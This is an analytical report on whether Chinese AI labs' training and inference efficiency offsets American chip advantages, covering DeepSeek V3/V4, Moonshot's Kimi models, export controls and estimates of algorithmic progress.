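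Anthropic therefore disagrees with Azhar and Petrovic about why Chinese models are so close today. It credits the labs' talent but puts most weight on smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Stricter enforcement should widen the gap a good deal if Anthropic is right, but will achieve less if Chinese models are close mostly because of better methods.

The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The frontier's effective compute is growing twelvefold a year. If Chinese methods are no more efficient than American ones, an elevenfold deficit would therefore put China about 12 months behind, which is the low end of the lead Anthropic forecasts. If Chinese methods were two to four times as efficient, the American lead would shrink to between five and eight months, no longer than it is now. Anthropic's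 forecast of a longer, growing lead depends on more compute also leading to better methods.

In early 2025 Rhodium Group doubted that controls would produce such a ratio, because foreign engineers were still servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories and SMIC had reportedly doubled its yield of working Ascend chips to 40%. But Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's production at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total computing power.

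Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese labs for customers and accuses them of copying its models, and chips kept out of China may be available to American companies. Its requests include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and government help in exporting American AI. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but the paper doesn't estimate how much of China's performance comes from each loophole, so Anthropic's confidence that closing them would secure a long lead needs evidence from other sources.

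### If the danger lies at a fixed level

All of this is relevant to who is ahead, but a state's breakout time to a forbidden capability doesn't get longer when another country advances beyond that capability. If the capability is a fixed level, only the access effect matters.

Suppose an agreement forbids capability Y from the example, which takes 16 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and Country B can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Country B needs 1,600 days to reach Y with a multiplier of 1, 800 days with a multiplier of 2, and 200 days with a multiplier of 8. Country A's chip stock doesn't affect these times, so Country B reaches Y on the same day even though Country A may have models far beyond Y by then.

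Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a coordinated pause in AI development. The access effect would gradually let more developers build the models that others had agreed to forgo, so a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even those measures might not be enough. They also find that smaller developers catch up wherever leaders reach a ceiling on useful performance. An agreed limit on capability would act as such a ceiling, because it would stop the country with more chips from using the performance effect while the access effect continued to help the one with fewer.

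Chips still matter under a fixed level because Country A, with eight times as many chips, could break out eight times as fast. But comparing the two chip stocks is no longer a measure of safety.

The comparison becomes relevant again if the leader can use its better models for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software, where a stronger model could find vulnerabilities before a weaker one exploits them. The danger from a hacking model therefore depends partly on how capable the defenders' models are. Biology may be different, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. A model that its developers couldn't control would also be dangerous at the same level of capability whichever country built it.

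## What Chinese labs changed in training and running models

The two- to fourfold efficiency multiplier is inferred from chip counts and release dates. The labs' technical reports describe the methods behind it, often with measurements. Some methods reduce the FLOP needed to train a model, which raises the multiplier. Others raise chip utilisation during training, or free chips for other work by reducing the number needed to run the finished model.

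Almost all the models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part relates a token to the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes the token by itself. The feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters. As the model generates text, it stores a pair of vectors (a key and a value) for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. This attention cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory.

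### Mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published unusually full figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas an ordinary, or dense, model uses all of its parameters. In nearly every layer, V3 replaces the single large feed-forward network with 256 small ones, called experts, and adds a shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and selects the top eight.

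Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition needed to run the model forwards, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was about:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, but it would also have been more capable, so the real saving is smaller. DeepSeek's previous generation is a better guide. Its mixture-of-experts model V2, released in May 2024, needed 42.5% fewer GPU hours per training token than the company's dense 67-billion-parameter model, and performed better.

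The design needs less arithmetic but more memory. The router might pick any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of a server's eight H800s.

A mixture-of-experts model works well only if the work is spread across its experts. The experts sit on different chips, and if the router sends too much work to a few of them, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a small bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. This reduces idle time without relying on a penalty.

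### Slow connections and 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every layer had to send tokens across the network to their experts and collect the results. With the H800's slow connections, these transfers took about as long as the calculations. Chips that waited for each transfer to finish would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps calculation with communication. It feeds batches of text into the stack of layers from both ends, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while tokens from another are in transit. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside a server. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data. With these measures, nearly all of the communication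 happened during calculation, which would nearly double the speed of a run with no overlap.

V3 also did most of its multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory but doesn't change the number of FLOP. 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a single very large value in a matrix can squeeze all the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 values passing through the model and to each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek's software moved the running totals to more precise hardware after every 128 terms. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

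DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Others had trained models with 8-bit numbers before, but DeepSeek was the first to show publicly that it worked for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

### V3's utilisation and the $5.6 million figure

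Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the training compute by that number gives the speed that each chip achieved:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as the H100's, so utilisation was about 34%. It was 33% counting all 2.788 million GPU-hours of the run, including the stages after pretraining. Utilisation was only 17% relative to the 8-bit peak. The true values are somewhat higher, because the six-FLOP rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention.

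A utilisation of 34% is ordinary. V3 was cheap to train mainly because the model needed little arithmetic. The elaborate engineering was impressive, but it mostly made up for the H800's slow connections, which would otherwise have pushed utilisation far below normal.

The well-known cost figure comes from the same hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

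2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure estimates the cost of renting the chips for one successful run, which used a cluster of 2,048 chips for about two months. It excludes salaries, the price of buying the cluster, and earlier experiments, which usually cost more than the final run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Post-training appears to cost almost nothing partly because V3 learned to reason from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models, whose training is also left out of the total. The American allegation that DeepSeek also learned from American models is a separate objection.

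A price of $5.6 million is believable for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the GPU hours are consistent with the size of the model. The figure is not an estimate of another company's cost of developing V3 from scratch.

### Compressed attention, from V3 to V4

V3's other main technique, multi-head latent attention, helps little in training but a great deal in running the model. Attention has many "heads", which capture different relationships in the text, and an ordinary model stores a separate key and value for each head. V3 stores one short vector per token, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all the heads, and this accounts for the 93% cut in attention memory. Using less memory lets one chip serve more users at once or handle longer texts.

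The method has spread beyond China. South Korea's SK Telecom used it in A.X K2, which it planned to train on 512 Nvidia B200 chips in about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). This is an example of the access effect, since a developer with a few hundred chips got a technique from DeepSeek for free.

Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the number of entries still grows with the text, and each new token still has to look through them. DeepSeek tackled this in V4, which it released in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that alternate from layer to layer. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro works as follows:

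- In the lightly compressed layers, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000. A small, fast component called an indexer scores these entries with 4-bit arithmetic, and the model attends only to the best 1,024.
- In the heavily compressed layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800, few enough to attend to all of them.
- Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

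At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the attention cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 7% of its cache. V4's cache is about 2% of the size of a common attention design's cache stored in 16-bit numbers, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also notes.

These figures apply only to extremely long texts. A short question needs little computation for attention, so the active parameters account for most of the arithmetic. V4-Pro has 49 billion of them and V3.2 has 37 billion, so V4-Pro should need about a third more compute per token on short questions. The saving is useful mainly for AI agents, which accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of files, search results and earlier steps during long tasks. Even then, the model may not be able to use all the text it has room for. In a test of finding several similar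 items in a long text, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million.

V4's attention also reduced the compute needed to train on long texts. DeepSeek introduced the sparse version when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens and used it for most of V4-Flash's training, but its report gives no separate figure for the compute saved.

Other changes in V4 slow training but improve the model or make training more stable. V4 widens the path that carries information from one layer to the next, which adds 6.7% to the running time of the affected training stage. DeepSeek also encountered loss spikes, sudden jumps in error that can force a lab to return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. One of its two remedies, choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model, slows training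 by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a spike.

The two V4 models allow a rare comparison of training efficiency within one lab. V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens:

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three-quarters of V3's pretraining compute, and V3.2 had further training on top of that. In DeepSeek's own tests before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, though it was worse on the hardest mathematics test and on one of the two coding tests. DeepSeek could therefore build a somewhat better model with at least a quarter less compute, 16 months after V3. The saving would probably have been larger if DeepSeek had aimed only to minimize training compute, because training such a small model on so many tokens uses that compute inefficiently. However, the resulting model needs very little compute to run.

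### Hiding communication on Nvidia and Huawei chips

V4 also improves on V3's handling of communication. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups. While a chip calculates on one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends off the results of the last, all within a single program. The program ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in ordinary inference on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work that is sensitive to delays, such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

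DeepSeek also calculated how fast connections must be for this to work. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can hide the communication for 6.1 × 10^12 operations per second. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second therefore needs about 160 gigabytes per second, roughly what V3's links provided inside each server. Faster connections bring little further benefit. If this holds in practice, it makes the limit on connection speed in the original American export controls less effective. Connections still matter, though, and Moonshot recommends running its largest model on groups of at least 64 chips with fast links between them.

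### Moonshot's optimiser

The optimiser Muon more directly reduces the FLOP needed for training. An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon rescales the change to a whole matrix of parameters together. A few directions usually dominate the raw change, and Muon makes all directions count about equally.

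Any change to a matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations and Σ contains the strengths of the different directions. Muon replaces this with approximately UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths to 1. Calculating the three parts exactly would be slow, so V4 uses ten rounds of matrix multiplication instead. The first eight bring the strengths close to 1, and the last two settle them at 1.

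The American researcher Keller Jordan and several colleagues published the Muon optimizer in 2024 but had tried it only on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot showed how to use it in large-scale training by limiting the growth of the parameters and adjusting the size of their updates. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reported that Moonshot's test model, Moonlight, got better results than comparable models with fewer FLOP. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the training compute, one of the largest single savings in training that any Chinese lab has reported.

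Scaling up further made training unstable because some attention scores grew without limit. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot added a step that shrinks the parameters that produce the scores whenever the scores get too large. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4.

K2 otherwise resembles V3, but it has 384 experts in each layer instead of 256, and still uses eight per token. Moonshot found that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). But the returns diminish. Moonshot estimates that going from V3's ratio of total to active experts to K2's saves only about 13% of training compute. The extra experts also need more memory.

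### Kimi K3's architecture

Moonshot took the same approach much further with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. The company changed how information moves along the text, between layers and to the experts.

K3 replaces most of its attention across the text with a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention keeps an entry for every earlier token, while each head of Kimi Delta Attention keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. For each new token, the model fades some of the table's old contents and adds new ones. Because the table never grows, doubling the length of a text doubles the work, whereas with ordinary attention it quadruples the work.

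A table of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, so K3 keeps DeepSeek's latent attention in about every fourth layer, where it can still look up any earlier token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 69 layers with fixed-size tables and 24 with latent attention. Only those 24 have a cache that grows with the text, so the cache takes up about a quarter of the space it would need if all 93 layers used latent attention.

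A small change in the mathematics made this method run fast on real chips. The calculation divides by a running product of all the recent fading. In Moonshot's earlier version, that product could get so close to zero that the result was too large for a 16-bit number, so part of the work had to use a slower procedure that bypassed the chip's matrix-multiplication units. K3 limits how much can fade at each step, which keeps the result below e^80 over a block of 16 tokens. That fits in a 16-bit number, so the slower procedure is no longer needed (Diogenes, *Kimi K3*). This kind of improvement is hard to see from outside because the chips finish sooner but the FLOP count hardly changes.

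K3 lets a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives only a running sum of everything before it, which dilutes the early contributions. Giving every layer access to every earlier one would require too much memory and communication, so Moonshot groups the layers into eight blocks and stores one summary for each block.

K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers but shortens the list to 3,584 before sending it to the specialised experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. This halves the traffic to each expert and makes the experts smaller, so the model can have more of them. Researchers at Nvidia had published the idea the previous winter.

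An experiment by Tencent shows that such savings are not automatic. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) compared compressed and ordinary experts in a model with 8 billion parameters, with each version trained on 200 billion tokens. The compressed version scored only 0.21 points higher on text benchmarks and 0.37 points higher on tasks combining images and text. The experts in both versions needed the same FLOP, but the compressed version trained 27% slower on software that Tencent had not yet optimised. A lab that copied K3's design from the published description could easily lose time at first.

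Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that the new architecture, training methods and data together make K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, which means K3's methods should need about 40% of the compute for the same result. K2 is Moonshot's own model from a year before, so the figure doesn't show whether Moonshot's methods are better than American ones.

K3 also used far more compute. It has 104 billion active parameters, 3.2 times as many as K2, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, K3 had 3.2 times the training compute and, with the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, eight times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that increase would have come from using more chips or using them for longer.

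AI now does some of this efficiency work. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. In one test, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse-attention kernel by 55%. If labs can increasingly use AI in place of scarce specialists, they should be able to adapt new methods more quickly to unfamiliar chips, including Huawei's.

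### Qwen's sparse models and MiniMax's attention

Alibaba's Qwen team tried a similar combination earlier and on a smaller scale. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token, and three-quarters of its layers use attention with a fixed-size memory. Alibaba said the model outperformed Qwen3-32B, a dense model, for less than a tenth of the training cost. Part of that saving came from training on fewer than half as many tokens, so the architecture doesn't account for all of it.

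Attention methods that use less compute are not always an improvement, as MiniMax found. Its M1 model of June 2025 used a fixed-size memory in most layers, and needed a quarter as many FLOP as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. But MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for M2 a few months later, because its engineers had found that the more efficient kind did worse on multi-step reasoning, a weakness that became clear only in larger models. In 2026 MiniMax published a sparse method closer to DeepSeek's approach, which stores everything and reads only a selection.

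Moonshot evidently thinks its one-in-four mixture solves the problem. K3's strong results on long tasks support this, although a model with so many parameters might also have done well with other kinds of attention.

### Chinese training runs are growing

The same six-FLOP rule gives the pretraining compute of several Chinese models:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
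|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 33 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 33 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–2.1 × 10^25 |

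K2.5's total includes both K2's original training and Moonshot AI's further training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). The range for K3 assumes that Moonshot used at least as many tokens as it did for K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. None of the figures includes reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's largest training run tripled in size in 16 months. At V3's speed per chip, V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or 160 days on V3's 2,048 chips. It would take 16 days on the roughly 20,000 H-series chips that Liang described to investors in May 2026, so DeepSeek now has enough hardware for considerably larger runs.

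At McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year, frontier runs would have grown nearly sevenfold over the same 16 months, so DeepSeek's training compute has fallen further behind in relative terms. Moonshot has kept up better, as its training compute grew between three and seven times from K2 to K3. Efficiency has therefore not replaced growth in compute at either lab. Both labs' runs are still far below the 10^26 FLOP training cap in the earlier example. V4-Pro used about a tenth of that, and K3 probably used between a tenth and a fifth.

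### Larger savings in running models than in training them

The clearest savings in training are factors of about two or three, such as Muon's halving of compute and the 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3. Savings in running a model can be much larger, at least with long texts, where DeepSeek V4's attention cache is one-fiftieth the size of a common design's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, is mainly about compressing the cache further so that agents cost less to run.

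Storing parameters as 4-bit numbers also helps mostly with running models. V4 and K3 do this for their experts, after a stage of training that adapts the model to the lower precision. This halves the memory those parameters need compared with 8 bits, but K3 still takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 H800s just to hold it. DeepSeek notes that 4-bit parameters don't speed up arithmetic on existing chips when the other numbers in the calculation have 8 bits. Future chips could in theory do this calculation a third more efficiently.

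Labs also save compute by storing the attention cache for repeated text instead of recalculating it. A coding agent, for example, resends the same files and instructions with each request. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that 56.3% of the input matched stored text when DeepSeek was serving V3 and R1. Each H800 could therefore take in 9,213 tokens a second while processing only 4,026 of them. Moonshot reports a match rate above 90% for coding and charges a tenth of the usual price for the matching text. American companies offer similar discounts for repeated input, so this is unlikely to be a Chinese advantage.

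A government that had suspended public AI services to break an agreement would gain less from more efficient inference. It would still benefit during reinforcement learning, because the model generates huge amounts of text in that kind of training.

Several of the most useful techniques came from American researchers before Chinese labs developed them further:

| Technique | What it saves | Size of the saving | First publication | Known adopters |
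|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training and inference compute; needs more memory | 42.5% of training cost (V2 against a dense model) | Google, 2017; DeepSeek's version with many small experts, 2024 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| Multi-head latent attention | Inference memory | Up to 93% of the attention cache | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot, Z.ai, Ant Group, SK Telecom |
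| 8-bit training | Training time and memory | Up to twice the speed in matrix multiplication | DeepSeek, December 2024, for a very large model | DeepSeek, Ant Group |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | Idle time in training and inference | Nearly half of V3's training time at most; 1.5–1.73 times faster inference in V4 | DualPipe, December 2024; V4's version, April 2026 | DeepSeek |
| Muon | Training compute | About half | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai |
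| Compressed and sparse attention | Inference compute and memory; some training compute | 73% of FLOP per token and 90% of the cache at a million tokens (V4-Pro against V3.2) | DeepSeek, 2025 (sparse) and 2026 (compressed) | DeepSeek; Z.ai (sparse only) |
| Attention with a fixed-size memory in most layers | Inference compute and memory | About three-quarters of the cache in K3 | MiniMax, January 2025, for a very large model | Alibaba, Moonshot; MiniMax dropped it |
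| Compressed experts | Communication and memory | Half of the traffic to each expert in K3 | Nvidia, winter 2025–26 | Moonshot; Tencent in tests |
| 4-bit parameters | Inference memory | Half, compared with 8 bits | OpenAI, August 2025, in an open-weight model | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Reusing stored input | Inference compute | 56% of input at DeepSeek; over 90% of coding input at Moonshot | Several developers, 2023–24 | Most large providers |

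## How much of the saving is general progress

Chinese labs are estimated to be two to four times as efficient as American labs at the same date. This estimate already adjusts for the new methods that become available during the months by which Chinese labs lag. The size of the adjustment depends on how fast methods improve in general, and estimates of that rate vary considerably.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

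Researchers usually express an improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a third of the compute, the gain is 3. This is the same ratio as the efficiency multiplier, except that it compares two methods or two years instead of two labs.

The best-known estimate of the yearly rate comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and elsewhere. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its year, and used the effect of the year to measure how far methods had improved. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, an average of 2.5-fold a year. The same work also found that efficiency doubled every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, and the rate is usually rounded to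 threefold.

Newer models also tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the year from the effect of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that this bias may have inflated the estimated total by about a factor of ten. Removing it would lower the rate to about twofold a year.

The 2024 estimate measures how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for what people want from them. Ordinary benchmarks don't work over long periods either, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and later models close to 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their formula, a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's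 difficulty:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Many models have results on several benchmarks, so the fit can link even models that share no benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

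Putting every model on one scale also let the researchers estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their rate is higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. However, a single capability number doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between tasks. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. This weakens comparisons between countries, because a lab that trains its models for the benchmarks in the collection will look more efficient than it is.

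### Correcting for lateness

Once there is a yearly rate, the correction is simple:

lateness factor = yearly rate ^ (months behind ÷ 12)

At threefold a year, a lab seven months behind needs 3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9 times less compute than the original developer did, without any advantage of its own. Dividing Azhar and Petrovic's four-to-seven-times estimate by 1.9 leaves 2.1 to 3.7. Other rates give quite different answers:

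| Yearly progress | Where the rate comes from | Lateness factor at seven months | What remains of four to seven times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2024 estimate with the bias removed | 1.5 | 2.7–4.7 |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate, rounded | 1.9 | 2.1–3.7 |
| 5.3-fold | Fast end of the 2024 confidence interval | 2.6 | 1.5–2.7 |
| 10-fold | Rumours about leading labs | 3.8 | 1.0–1.8 |

Davidson (2026) reports the rumours in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but doesn't vouch for them. If they are true, Chinese labs might have no advantage.

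The starting estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that American compute grows 2.8-fold a year, while by McGuire's figure the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, an eightfold gap in chips and a seven-month lag imply a raw multiplier of 3.5, which falls to 1.8 after correcting for general progress of threefold a year. A longer lag both lowers the raw multiplier and increases the correction. With a nine-month lag and 2.8-fold growth, the raw multiplier is 3.7, and dividing by a correction of 2.3 leaves 1.6. Two to four is still a fair central range, but correcting the errors that are easiest to identify would mostly lower it.

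Moonshot estimates that its methods became 2.5 times as compute-efficient in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, slightly less than general progress at the usual rate would give. The Muon optimizer's halving of training compute is equivalent to between seven and eight months of general progress. These figures give no sign that Moonshot is finding efficiency gains faster than the field. It could still have an advantage, because a lab can keep a constant lead while improving only as fast as everyone else.

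Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1 suggests a larger advantage. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses ten times as much for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, the model R1 was built on, so correcting for general progress reduces the tenfold difference to about fivefold. But the o1 figure is speculative. GPT-4o also handles images and sound, which V3 doesn't, and R1 came close to o1 only on some benchmarks.

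### Gains that grow with scale

The lateness correction treats progress as a steady rate that applies equally to every lab. Gundlach and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The combined gain over an older design was 7.9-fold, but multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped a good deal. If small gains at Chinese labs overlap to the same degree, eight improvements of 20% would make a lab about 2.7 times as efficient, rather than the 4.3 times implied by multiplication.

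Much larger gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was a better rule, published by DeepMind in 2022, for dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

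A little algebra shows how a gain can depend on scale. As compute C grows, a model's error falls towards a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Suppose the distance from the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−α) with an old method and C^(−β) with a new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the new method saves the same factor in every run. If β is larger, the saving keeps growing with the size of the run. In the experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, so any figure for a frontier model involves a very long extrapolation.

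Every serious lab in both countries adopted these two changes long ago, so the changes can't explain a difference in efficiency today. But they make the long-run average a poor guide to progress in any particular seven months. When there has been no such change recently, a lab that trains later gains little from the delay, and more of its efficiency must come from its own work or from learning from other models. After a major change, the correction should be much larger than 1.9.

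The measured rate also depends on the size of the run. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a lab trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods would match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5.

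Davidson suspects that the rumoured tenfold gains come from the calculation that gives the higher figure, which compares the compute used for a new, larger model with what the old methods would need to match it. A Chinese lab that is catching up instead uses new methods to rebuild an old model with less compute than the original took. If gains grow with scale, the lab's gain in this example would be at most 2.5-fold, so the tenfold correction in the table is probably too large.

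When both countries adopt a method whose gain grows with scale, the country with more compute gains more, so its lead in effective compute widens. A fixed gain would leave the ratio unchanged. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If the gain follows the formula above between those points, it rises by about 26% with each eightfold increase in compute. An eight-to-one advantage in chips would then become about ten to one in effective compute. One such method has a modest effect, but the effects of several could add up.

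A lab with few chips may also fail to notice these methods. At 10^20 FLOP, the method in the example improves efficiency by only 10%. Several Chinese labs seem to accept only gains of at least 20%, so their researchers would discard it after a small trial and never learn that it makes a large run four times as efficient. They can skip the search once another lab has shown that a method works at scale, but then they are benefiting from general progress.

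### Spending on experiments

Epoch AI has estimated how three developers divide their research compute between the final training runs of released models and everything else, including experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated the cost of their final runs by converting each model's FLOP into dollars, with assumed ranges for utilisation and for the rental price of a chip. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from its percentages:

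| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

These figures measure spending, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between trials and after failed jobs. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain. Much of it comes from Hailuo, the company's video model. Without Hailuo, the central estimate is 12.2%, close to the other two.

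A lab that could keep up just by copying would need few experiments and could put most of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs partly fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Both Chinese companies evidently still have to work out a great deal for themselves.

OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on compute for everything other than final training runs. These gaps are far larger than the eight-to-one ratio between American and Chinese chip stocks. Some Chinese labs are richer than MiniMax and Z.ai, and scarcity may lead these two to choose experiments more carefully. Even so, they would have to learn far more from each experiment than OpenAI does to discover new methods faster.

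Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives similar reasons for scepticism. It examines whether any source of efficiency helps labs with about a tenth of the frontier's compute much more than it helps frontier labs. Inventing better methods probably doesn't. A lab with less compute may be more willing to try a radical idea, because a failed run costs a frontier lab many times more. But modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute than most labs.

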